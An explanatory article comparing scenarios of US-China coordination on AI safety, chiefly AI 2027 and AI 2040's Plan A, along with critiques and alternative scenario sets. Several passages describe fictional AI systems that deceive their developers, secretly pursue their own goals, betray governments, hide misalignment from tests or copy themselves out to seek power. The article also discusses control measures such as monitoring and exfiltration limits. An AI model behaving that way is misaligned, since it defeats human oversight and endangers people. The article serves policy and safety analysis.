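# Scenarios of international coordination on AI safety and their plausibility

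## What a coordination scenario is and what it means to call one plausible

A coordination scenario describes a possible future in which states agree to restrain or jointly govern the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Most centre on the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable systems. Most also start from the worry that AI may become dangerous faster than anyone learns to make it safe. Researchers, think tanks and AI companies have written these scenarios as stories, policy plans and planning exercises for officials. The agreements range from an emergency line between two governments to a complete stop to AI development, and not everyone who writes a scenario expects it to happen.

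### Why safety might take an agreement between states

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody can check its work. Developers train a modern system on text, examples and feedback and then watch what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story about the near future of AI, describes how a company can therefore write down the principles it wants a system to follow and train the system on them, but cannot confirm that the training worked. The company can only report that the system seems to comply so far.

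The difficulty grows as AI systems become more capable than the people supervising them. Superintelligence, which nobody has built, means AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every mental task. Definitions vary a little. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that such a system would also be faster and cheaper than people.

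Two more ideas, compute and the intelligence explosion, explain the hurry. Compute means the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI, and the processing those chips deliver. Researchers often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Most proposals for limiting AI work by limiting compute, because chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that could follow once AI systems do most AI research themselves. *AI 2027* gives an example. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the compute needed to train a system of a given ability. If automated researchers improved those methods 100 times faster, the compute needed would halve every 3.65 days. In the example, this stops after perhaps five to ten halvings, when the easy improvements run out. Those halvings would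 take human researchers years, but automated researchers would finish them in weeks, and a safety team working at human speed would have only those weeks to do its work.

Suppose two developers each choose between working carefully and working fast. Working fast keeps a developer from falling behind a fast rival and puts it ahead of a careful one, so each does better by working fast whatever the other does. Both end up with less safety than they would have chosen together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the term to the AI industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government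 to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research, which is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown.

Whether the race has this structure depends on what its participants believe. A government has a lot to gain from winning if it expects alignment to be easy, but little if it expects rushed AI to escape everyone's control, including its own.

A state can break the deadlock among its own companies by passing a law, but the law won't bind companies abroad, which is the main reason to involve other states. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if export controls on chips and very strong cybersecurity preserved the American lead, the US government could control the most advanced development through domestic regulation, at least for a while. The AI company Anthropic also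 relies on that lead in an essay sketching two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, which argues that democracies must stay ahead and will keep their large advantage in compute unless they squander it. Both arguments depend on how long the lead lasts, and Axios noted that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap.

### What states could agree to

Incident hotlines and shared research require the smallest concessions from states. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. The American text uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On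 AI* (2026), this is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence. A state that joins a hotline gives up some secrecy about its accidents. Shared safety research probably requires a slightly larger concession, since a method for controlling AI systems can also help a rival build more useful ones.

Common testing standards would specify which checks a powerful system must pass and who carries them out. A state that accepts them gives up the right to decide alone that a system is safe enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes building up to such standards in steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each AI company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress,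 with government help where the law impedes this. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, "to the extent this is possible". Under this scheme, which Amodei calls pacing and distinguishes from halting, companies would keep training new models but take the time to align them, and the evaluators would confirm that they had.

A verified slowdown goes further. The parties agree to limit the pace of AI progress and let each other check that they comply. Thomas Larsen, who led the AI Futures Project's work on such a plan, wants to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). States give up speed, and also secrecy about where they keep their chips and what they run on them. Scher and Thiergart describe the simplest version of the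 checking, in which foreign inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

States could also pool their most advanced work in a joint international project and each give up its own leading programme. The definition of a multilateral AI safety agreement used by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, allows for this. Under that definition, at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, would sign a binding framework that restricts AI development above some threshold "outside designated international companies or altogether".

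A halt is an agreement to stop work on more capable AI, for years or without a fixed end. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty of this kind, which would last until developers can build superintelligence safely. The paper acknowledges that the US would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear losses, but it argues that racing would be worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might develop more capable AI first and that the benefits of AI are large, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely.

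This ordering ranks the options by how much control a state gives up, which is only loosely related to how much AI development slows down. A joint project, for example, could in principle move very fast.

### Forecasts, recommendations and contrasting futures

*AI 2027* is a forecast in story form whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". The team wrote the story one period at a time, asking at each point what would most likely come next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the broad outline followed what the team thought most likely, but that nearly every specific detail was improbable. For example, the team gave a chance of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the story's AI systems develop.

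If a scenario contains ten successive events, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But the low probability of its exact sequence is a weak objection to a coordination scenario, because many different sequences could end in an agreement and what matters is their combined probability. Readers also should not find a scenario more likely because it is vivid and detailed, since each added detail can lower its probability but cannot raise it.

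*AI 2027* has two endings, but they are not equally serious predictions. The "race" ending was written first and followed from best guesses about what would happen. The "slowdown" ending was written afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

A recommended path starts from what its writers want to happen and works out in detail how it would go. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the US and China delay superintelligence by ten years, describes itself as "a recommendation, not a prediction", though plausible enough to aim for. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the story assumes the government does what the project recommends. Writing it out tests the plan, a process he calls scenario scrutiny, because many plans sound fine in summary but fail once someone tries to describe their execution year by year. He had already found one fault in *AI 2040*,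 which is that almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation would more realistically come first and make the deal easier to get. A recommended path that survives this scrutiny gives some reason to think the plan would work if governments adopted it, but very little reason to think they will.

Other authors write a set of contrasting futures and attach no probabilities. CFG's team, for example, listed 25 factors that could shape AI, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the multilateral safety agreement exists. These variables allow 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the result as five scenarios, some with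 more than one ending.

The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. It also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because they seemed less useful to policymakers, not because they seemed unlikely. An agreement that appears in such a set has therefore been judged coherent and interesting, but has not been assigned a probability.

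Authors can mix these kinds. Anthropic's two futures for 2028 contrast with each other, but Anthropic uses them to argue for one policy, so they are more like a recommendation than like CFG's set.

### Four questions inside the word "plausible"

Someone who calls a coordination scenario plausible may mean that states could reach the agreement, that they could check compliance, that the agreement would last, or that it would make AI safer. Each of these needs different evidence, and people who argue about plausibility are often arguing about different claims.

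Whether states could reach an agreement depends mostly on politics. The best evidence is what governments and companies have said and done, along with the record of earlier arms control treaties. Simulation games, in which people play governments under pressure, provide some further evidence, as do formal models of when restraint benefits a state. Scenarios themselves are weak evidence here, because their writers decide what political leaders do. A reader who commented on the announcement of *AI 2040* made roughly this complaint, arguing that the story assumes political leaders will see AI and the rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028, when most politicians treat them as separate issues.

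Verification, meaning the inspections, devices and records one party uses to check that another keeps its word, is largely an engineering question. Scher and Thiergart isolate that question by assuming "substantial political will" and asking only whether a well-resourced state could cheat unnoticed. They judge that checking many possible agreements is likely feasible, even soon, if the monitored countries take some part in it, though the vast majority of the methods they review still need years of research. Their findings don't show whether the political will is going to appear.

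An agreement that states can reach and verify may still collapse. Each party has some temptation to defect, meaning to break the agreement openly or secretly for an advantage, and that temptation may grow as better methods let a covert project do more with fewer chips. In the "Unstable Pause" ending of CFG's "Diplomacy" scenario, competition drives developers back to building larger systems. Formal models can show which penalties and odds of detection would make cheating not worth the risk, and the history of treaties shows how long states have tolerated comparable limits.

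Whether an agreement would make AI safer gets too little attention. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time well. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He now believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Whether he is right depends on how much alignment researchers would achieve in that time, which neither treaty history nor chip engineering can settle. A limit could also do harm if it held back careful developers while a covert project continued.

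The four answers depend on one another. Scher and Thiergart suggest that good verification could itself help bring about an agreement, since a government will sign more readily if it expects to catch cheating. A scenario can also do well on one question and badly on another. The US and China have already agreed to a hotline, which should be easy to keep but does nothing by itself to slow a race. A halt would give alignment research the most time if it held, but it would require governments to concede far more than they have so far.

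## Two detailed stories of a US-China agreement: AI 2027 and AI 2040

Both endings of *AI 2027* include a deal between the United States and China, and in both, AI systems do most of the bargaining. In the "race" ending, each government relies by 2029 on a superintelligent adviser that secretly has its own goals. The advisers persuade the two countries to end their arms build-up and to replace the advisers themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is meant to enforce the treaty. But the advisers have designed it to serve their own goals, and it later exterminates humanity.

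In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the leading American company catches its system deceiving it, returns to an older model whose reasoning people can read, and builds a trustworthy successor from it. In 2028 that successor negotiates with China's best AI, which is still misaligned. Under the public treaty, both countries switch to tamper-evident chips that run only treaty-compliant AI systems. In private, the Chinese AI betrays its government in return for a share of the resources of space.

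When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, it said it did not endorse many of the choices in the slowdown ending. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a review of the debate over the sequel, compares that ending to a desperate last gamble rather than a strategy. Neither deal in *AI 2027* would make a good model, because the governments sign only after handing the negotiation to AI systems they can't check. In the sequel, they sign earlier, while people still do the negotiating.

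### A plan tested by telling it as a story

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors, on 9 July 2026. The main text is about 90 pages long, and more than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as verification and economics. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a close reading of the scenario, reports that when the writing began, Larsen gave roughly even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by that year.

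*AI 2040* makes one large assumption, which is that America chooses wisely. Everyone else acts as they realistically would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and rewrote parts of the new scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team therefore spent much of its effort on whether China would agree. The assumption suits advice to the American government, whose officials can decide what America does but have to predict how China will respond.

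Scenario scrutiny is supposed to expose conflicts between a plan's parts. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026), a reply to a critic who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reports that writing up an appealing idea often revealed that it contradicted something else, which forced a choice between the two. For example, if governments slow research for a decade, chips keep accumulating, and a race that restarts later will run much faster. The plan therefore had to add a way of getting rid of those chips.

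But readers can't scrutinise how a president would overcome opposition to the plan, because *AI 2040* assumes this step without showing it. The story predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) lists other obstacles: private owners of laboratories and data centres, a Congress that controls money and legislation, courts that hear property claims, and a Senate that must consent to formal treaties.

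### From the 2028 election to the handover in 2040

In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law that changes little. By the 2028 election AI is the main issue, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. Washington has more shocks like the one from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026, and officials become convinced that they are losing control. Analysts keep warning, though, that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone. In 2029 the president calls for an end to the race and proposes a joint regime to China, which accepts.

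The rules for the first year are crude because they must be quick to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare the chips they have bought and sold. Each country sends inspectors to the other, and by the end of the year each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Meanwhile nobody starts a new training run, so AI stops becoming more capable, but companies can keep running the models they already have. Each side fits the other's data centres with devices that confirm no training is going on. Most other countries join within the year, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

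Research restarts in 2030 under four principles. Buy Time means slowing down whenever safety requires it, especially to prevent an intelligence explosion. Total Research Transparency means companies publish how they train their models. Diffuse AI Broadly means letting more companies and countries catch up with the leaders, which Daniel Kokotajlo expects to follow from the first two principles. Reversibility means being able to undo the progress made under the deal if it breaks down. Kokotajlo described this version in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

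Public transparency does not extend to customers' conversations with AI, though the monitoring of data centres raises a separate worry about government surveillance. Companies also keep secret their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping weights secret. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and terrorists might then use it to design biological weapons. A covert project could also use the weights to start its own intelligence explosion. On the scenario's default timeline, AI at the level of top experts is only two months from superintelligence.

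Each country regulates its own companies, with no world regulator above them, and can see what the others allow. Governments negotiate over anything that alarms them. The US and China share a ceiling on how capable AI systems may be, and they raise it at the same time and rate. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models, in monitored data centres, and the whole world can use them. Regulators steer progress towards larger computers and away from cleverer algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

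In the version Hamamoto read, the American economy is growing by about 50% a year by 2032, and fees for compute and robots fund a "citizen's dividend" for every American adult. Growth this fast threatens the deal. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, so that after ten years America's economy is nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. The parties therefore cap growth at about one doubling a year and confine the new AI-run industry to special economic zones that all of them can inspect.

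In 2035 AI matches top human experts in every field, and the parties stop raising the limit on its capabilities. They don't yet trust these systems, so they rely on what researchers call control, which means preventing an AI from doing serious harm even if it wants to. Data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries monitor each system and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers deliberately build some misaligned systems, under tight security, to learn what they attempt. AI 2040 places the pause at this point because these measures probably wouldn't contain a superintelligence.

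Behind these walls, vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could do so in a few years, provided the AIs are honest. If they haven't solved it, the plan lets the pause continue.

In the story they have solved it by about 2040, and governments start handing over power to AIs. Alexander writes that human leaders keep control of policy while the AIs take over sovereignty. A president still runs the country from day to day, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Progress towards superintelligence then resumes under looser rules. By this point humans can no longer shut everything down, so the principle of reversibility ends with the handover. The date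 of the handover matters less than whether the problem has been solved. Alexander writes that if aligned AIs asked for until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that time.

### Why the authors think China would agree

AI 2040 argues that China would agree mainly because it is losing. In the scenario, America leads in AI in 2029 and has far more compute, so its lead will grow. An agreement that holds both countries to the same ceiling would spare China a probable defeat and keep it level with the US. Chinese leaders also share some American fears, including mass unemployment and uncontrolled AI, and they worry about what the US might do to them if it reached superintelligence first. Inspectors and devices check compliance, so China doesn't have to trust American promises.

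This argument is reasonable if its premise holds. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn doubts that it does. 1a3orn puts the American lead in models at perhaps eight months and isn't sure that the lead will grow, that it would bring dominance, or that Beijing would notice if it did. China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies, and as a rising power it may not believe that it needs one of the most intrusive agreements in history. A co-author of the scenario conceded in reply that the case for China signing would weaken considerably if China caught up, but said that America would then have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but it means the two countries may want a deal most at different times.

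*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026), which the same team published a day after the scenario, asks people who understand politics better than they do to study how the Chinese Communist Party would view such a deal.

Kokotajlo's revised order of events puts domestic regulation first, which would make China's agreement less urgent. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing AI development in the US also slows it in China. If so, a US president could start without China's agreement, which removes one of the scenario's least likely steps.

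### The alternatives: Plans B, C, D and S

The story forks in 2029, and it also outlines four other choices. Co-author Eli Lifland estimated how long the dangerous period would last under each, measured from AI that can automate programming to AI that could take over the world. Hamamoto reports the figures, though Lifland is not confident in their exact values.

| Plan | What the United States does | Length of the dangerous period |
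| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Agrees on a verified slowdown with open research | about 6 years |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the lead on safety | about 2 years using cyberattacks, 3 if it also uses force |
| C | Relies on the leading company to spend part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years, or 1.5 with domestic regulation |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | about 1 year |
| S | Seeks a halt lasting at least a few years | no estimate |

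*AI 2040* rates Plan D, which roughly continues present policy, as the most likely course, well ahead of the plan it recommends. Plan C resembles the slowdown in *AI 2027*. In Plan B, the president merges the big American laboratories into one project under presidential control and tells other countries to join a coalition or become adversaries. Those countries ask how they can verify what the US is doing, but get no good answer because it won't admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AIs and risking war. *AI 2040* says Plan B could gain more time than Plan C if done well, but raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

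The main alternative to a slowdown is Plan S, which would halt AI development. AI 2040 prefers a slowdown mainly because it expects any treaty to end, as the START nuclear treaties did after about thirty years. The race would then resume, perhaps in a worse political climate and with little gained from the halt. A long halt would also give covert projects more time. Better chips and methods would eventually let someone train dangerous AI on ordinary university equipment, where inspectors could no longer find it. Alexander adds that the risk from other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, accumulates while the world waits for AI that might help with them.

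Most of this applies to Plan A too. It needs the deal to last from 2029 to 2040, and according to Friedman, the authors' analysis gives almost even odds that it would collapse or weaken badly within ten years. Their preference for Plan A over Plan S therefore depends on what the world would have gained before a collapse. Under Plan A, researchers would by then have studied much more capable AI and had its help. The authors accept that Plan S is better if the deal would be stable and building more capable AI early in it adds little to safety. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them wrote that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

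Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, disputes that AI help with alignment would be worth having. Soares argues, in comments quoted by Mowshowitz, that people who work on alignment with AIs will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is likely to be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who have come that far are unlikely to listen. He still calls Plan A the best concrete picture of a good future so far, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a halt.

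AI 2040 in effect allows this switch, since its pause can last as long as alignment remains unsolved. But someone has to recognise that it remains unsolved. Kokotajlo himself warns that a clever misaligned AI might hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so tests could fail to detect the misalignment. By 2035 governments would also depend on the new economy and would badly want to hear that the systems were safe. Soares's objection is therefore strongest at the end of the plan, when people must certify AI that may be cleverer than they are.

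A reader of the announcement, on the same side, also objected to transparency, arguing that if researchers publish everything, one of them will probably publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware. That reader would restrict the sharing of research instead. One reply accepted that restrictions could slow progress, but warned that secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another reader asked what would happen once both governments had such an algorithm in secret, since each could then run it without the other knowing.

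### Hostage data centres and "dry tinder"

Plan A lets compute grow to 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. Mutually assured compute destruction (MACD) is meant to ensure that this compute is destroyed if the deal collapses. The name adapts mutually assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side starts a nuclear war because both would perish in it.

The US and China each agree to build their new data centres where they would be hardest to defend from the other. China builds in Canada and the US in Mongolia, and the host countries receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. If the deal ends, the US and Canada move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China destroys them to keep them out of American hands. The same happens in reverse in Mongolia. Chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. Each country keeps some chips in "cold storage",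 out of its rival's reach and in the same proportions as before the deal, so a collapse should return both countries to roughly where they started.

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson doubts that it would, comparing the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with flammable structures for studying the fire. The extra compute may help make AI safe, but it also makes an intelligence explosion far faster if the deal fails.

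Davidson estimates how much growth in compute would speed up an intelligence explosion. The scenario's figures imply that compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes an explosion about five times faster. The two tenfold increases by 2033 would make it about 25 times faster (5²), so an explosion that would have lasted a year would take about two weeks. The four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it about 625 times faster (5⁴), cutting the year to about 14 hours.

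The result is very sensitive to the assumed factor, which is raised to the fourth power. The source gives a best guess of six rather than five, with an 80% range from 3.5 to 8. At 3.5 the explosion in 2040 would take about two and a half days, and at 8 about two hours. A reader of the LessWrong version of Davidson's essay made a better objection, which is that some steps take time however many chips one has. If 5% of the year consists of waiting for results that more compute can't hurry, the explosion takes at least 18 days. The estimate for 2040 is probably far too extreme, but the concern remains because even a few weeks would leave governments very little time to notice, confer and act.

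How much this matters depends on what one expects without a deal. Someone who is almost certain that an ordinary intelligence explosion would be fatal has little more to fear from a faster one. But for someone who expects compute shortages to prevent an explosion, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

The plan avoids this problem only if MACD works, and Davidson sees three ways it could fail. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, during which the cheating country could finish its explosion or smuggle out the weights. The cheater might also secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips and then defend its data centres. Davidson worries most about the third possibility, that the other country detects the violation and is able to respond but decides not to.

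The success of nuclear deterrence is little reason to expect MACD to work. Nuclear deterrence works when neither side fires, but if neither side fired after one cheated under MACD, every data centre would survive, including the cheater's. To carry out the threat against a cheating US, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that it would lose its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since the US could otherwise rebuild quickly, and by the 2030s that means most of the physical economy. Afterwards, China would be weaker relative to the US than before. In the scenario's 2040, the US has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%, but the US has 80% of the compute in cold storage and China has 8%.

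So the threat is least believable when China has to make it, and a president who wanted America's old advantage back might see a collapse as a way to get it. According to 1a3orn, China could also gain from wrecking both countries' compute, even if nobody had cheated, if its economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's. A dangerous AI project might also be harder to confirm than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because the only sign might be a panel of experts who disagree. Friedman adds that valuable, exposed data centres give governments a reason to strike first during a false alarm.

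Canada and Mongolia might object to their role in the plan. One critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't imagine Canadian voters welcoming thousands of Chinese data centres that were put there because Canada is an easy target. Mowshowitz doesn't consider this an especially hard part of the plan if the money is good enough.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but it would mean trusting AI with a decision to bomb, perhaps years before the date the plan sets for trusting AI with weapons.

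The authors knew about the "dry tinder" objection because Davidson had raised it on a draft. Larsen accepts that building the data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious worry and both verification and MACD are reliable. The authors have also suggested a version of the plan that limits compute and lets algorithms improve, which they think might be easier to enforce. Davidson leans towards this version too, partly because governments could add chips later if needed but would find it very hard to destroy chips that had become valuable.

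This alternative has drawbacks too. Algorithms leak to covert projects more easily than data centres do, and getting more from limited compute may mean using AI whose reasoning people can't read. Still, the objection applies mainly to MACD and the growth in compute that makes it necessary, and a US-China deal could do without both.

### Disputes and the division of gains

In the scenario, the deal comes under strain in 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on continual learning, which would let an AI keep learning on the job after its release. The commercial value would be huge, but regulators approve models by testing them before release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. American regulators want a ban, while Chinese regulators see no problem. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

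1a3orn objects that this is not a procedure. Countries usually sign agreements so that fixed rules will settle some of their disputes, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. In Plan A, a practice ends up banned if most governments, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe, and little would stop a heated argument from escalating to the destruction of both countries' data centres. 1a3orn suspects that the plan deliberately omits a tie-breaking rule because any rule that suited Washington would probably displease Beijing.

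One author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought that even loose bargaining over public evidence would improve on the present. Kokotajlo models the deal on the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when staff on both sides talked constantly and settled issues as they arose, rather than on a treaty that governments sign and then carry out separately. Rivals can cooperate this way in an emergency, but those allies had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see. In the continual-learning scene, by contrast, the two governments dispute whether the danger exists. Even if the deal would be better than nothing, the reply doesn't explain why a government would put its economy at a rival's mercy before it knew how disputes would end.

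Friedman objects to what China gains from the deal: access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and a place near the front. Those terms are the most likely to make Washington reject the deal. If the terms instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see the deal as containment. Good inspections would not make either version acceptable to the side that lost by it. For example, America's share of compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, though the total is vastly larger by then. Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall, fears that if the deal broke down at that point, China could use its industrial strength to achieve global dominance.

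The authors answer that Americans have reasons of their own to sign. AI might escape American control as easily as Chinese control, and a president or a company with superintelligence could end American democracy. Kokotajlo contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which threaten foreign enemies but are of little use in domestic politics. The answer is reasonable, but it will persuade only officials who already fear losing control more than they fear China. The authors seem to recognise this, since they have asked for work on versions that Washington might accept more readily, such as one that shares only part of the research. Friedman would start smaller still, with hotlines, common tests for particular dangers, and limited access to declared civilian data centres.

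### Which parts are forecasts and which are hopes

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the scenario, calls its method "selective optimism". As Mowshowitz summarises the complaint, readers of Plan A can't easily tell which events it recommends that governments bring about and which it predicts. Ngo would also have left out the dates, slowed the handover to AI, and put less weight on a race with China.

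Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful assumptions from the realistic ones, and defended the race framing on the grounds that Washington already thinks that way. Replying to a similar complaint from Krier, the authors admit they wish they had separated the two kinds of assumptions better. They still consider a story the least bad format, because writers of the usual policy paper can avoid committing to any definite future.

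The supplement helps with individual assumptions, but the scenario also seems to break its own rule that only America is unusually wise. The Consortium, whose members include China and dozens of other governments pursuing their own interests, repeatedly makes good decisions about which research to ban and when to pause. Krier points out that the public in the scenario can see what regulators are doing and why, in China as well as in America, and asks whether the authors know how the Chinese state works. Friedman objects that the scenario gives America China's power to command industry and gives China America's openness to auditors.

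### Doubts about superintelligence itself

The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to begin. He sees a gulf between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those, like himself, who don't, and says each side can hardly believe the other is serious. His doubt is about what very intelligent machines could do in the world, so he could be right even if AI keeps improving quickly.

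Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but agrees that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, because it would then have real drawbacks and no real benefits. The case for Plan A has always been conditional on that expectation. The condition affects how plausible the deal is as well as how desirable, because the deal happens only if the leaders of two governments come to believe in the danger at about the same time.

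Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which side is right and proposes that both agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic. If enough of them happened within a set period, both sides would become much more open to a slowdown. People who think the danger is exaggerated could sign because they don't expect these events to happen, and people who fear AI could sign because they do. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and who would honour it, since AI developers have already rushed past many supposed red lines.

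## Sets of alternative futures that compare agreement with racing, sabotage and a halt

A story such as *AI 2040* concentrates on one path. Several groups have instead described a handful of futures side by side, usually so that officials can test a policy against all of them. Agreement between states is one of several outcomes, and comparing the futures shows what their writers think agreement depends on.

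### Four strategies and the ways out of them

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher wrote it for the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), partly to collect about 400 research questions and sort them by the scenario in which an answer would help. They based the scenarios on strategies that people already advocate or that are already in effect, rather than generating them by combining variables.

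In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, and later use them to halt it, perhaps for decades. The off switch comes first because there is no consensus for a halt yet, and people who disagree about the danger might still want to be able to stop. In the "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere else. In "Light-Touch", private companies stay in charge with little regulation, as in early 2025. In "Threat of Sabotage", the US and China hold each other back by threatening to attack each other's AI projects, an arrangement close to mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

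Barnett and Scher rate how much of four dangers each future carries.

| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US National Project | high | low | high | high |
| Light-Touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

These ratings are the authors' own judgements of how dangerous each future would be if it came about. The difficulty of achieving a halt appears separately, in a list of drawbacks. Someone who expects most attempts at a halt to fail would want a rating for the attempt, which could be much worse than the rating for a halt that succeeds.

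The other three futures can also lead to a halt. The leaders of a national project might discover that their strategy is too dangerous and decide to enforce a halt, though they would then have to give up power. Under Light-Touch, companies that found alignment too hard could campaign for a halt. Threats of sabotage keep the peace only while each country can see the other's projects and could disrupt them before they produced a decisive advantage. This requires security at AI companies that keeps out terrorists but that a rival state can still get past. Maintaining these conditions might take so much agreed monitoring that the result would resemble an off switch.

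The order in which the countries stop depends on the size of the American lead. If it is large, the US could stop its own companies first and negotiate while China catches up, and this sacrifice would show that it took the danger seriously. If the lead is small, both countries have to stop together. Kokotajlo makes a similar case for regulating at home first.

Barnett and Scher think a warning shot, an alarming but survivable AI incident, could prompt a halt. For example, developers might catch an AI system plotting against them, or a system might copy itself out of its developer's computers and try to gain power. But they don't count on this, because evidence that convinces some people doesn't convince others, and governments might fix only the particular fault. They think the hardest part of building an off switch is winning over the main decision-makers.

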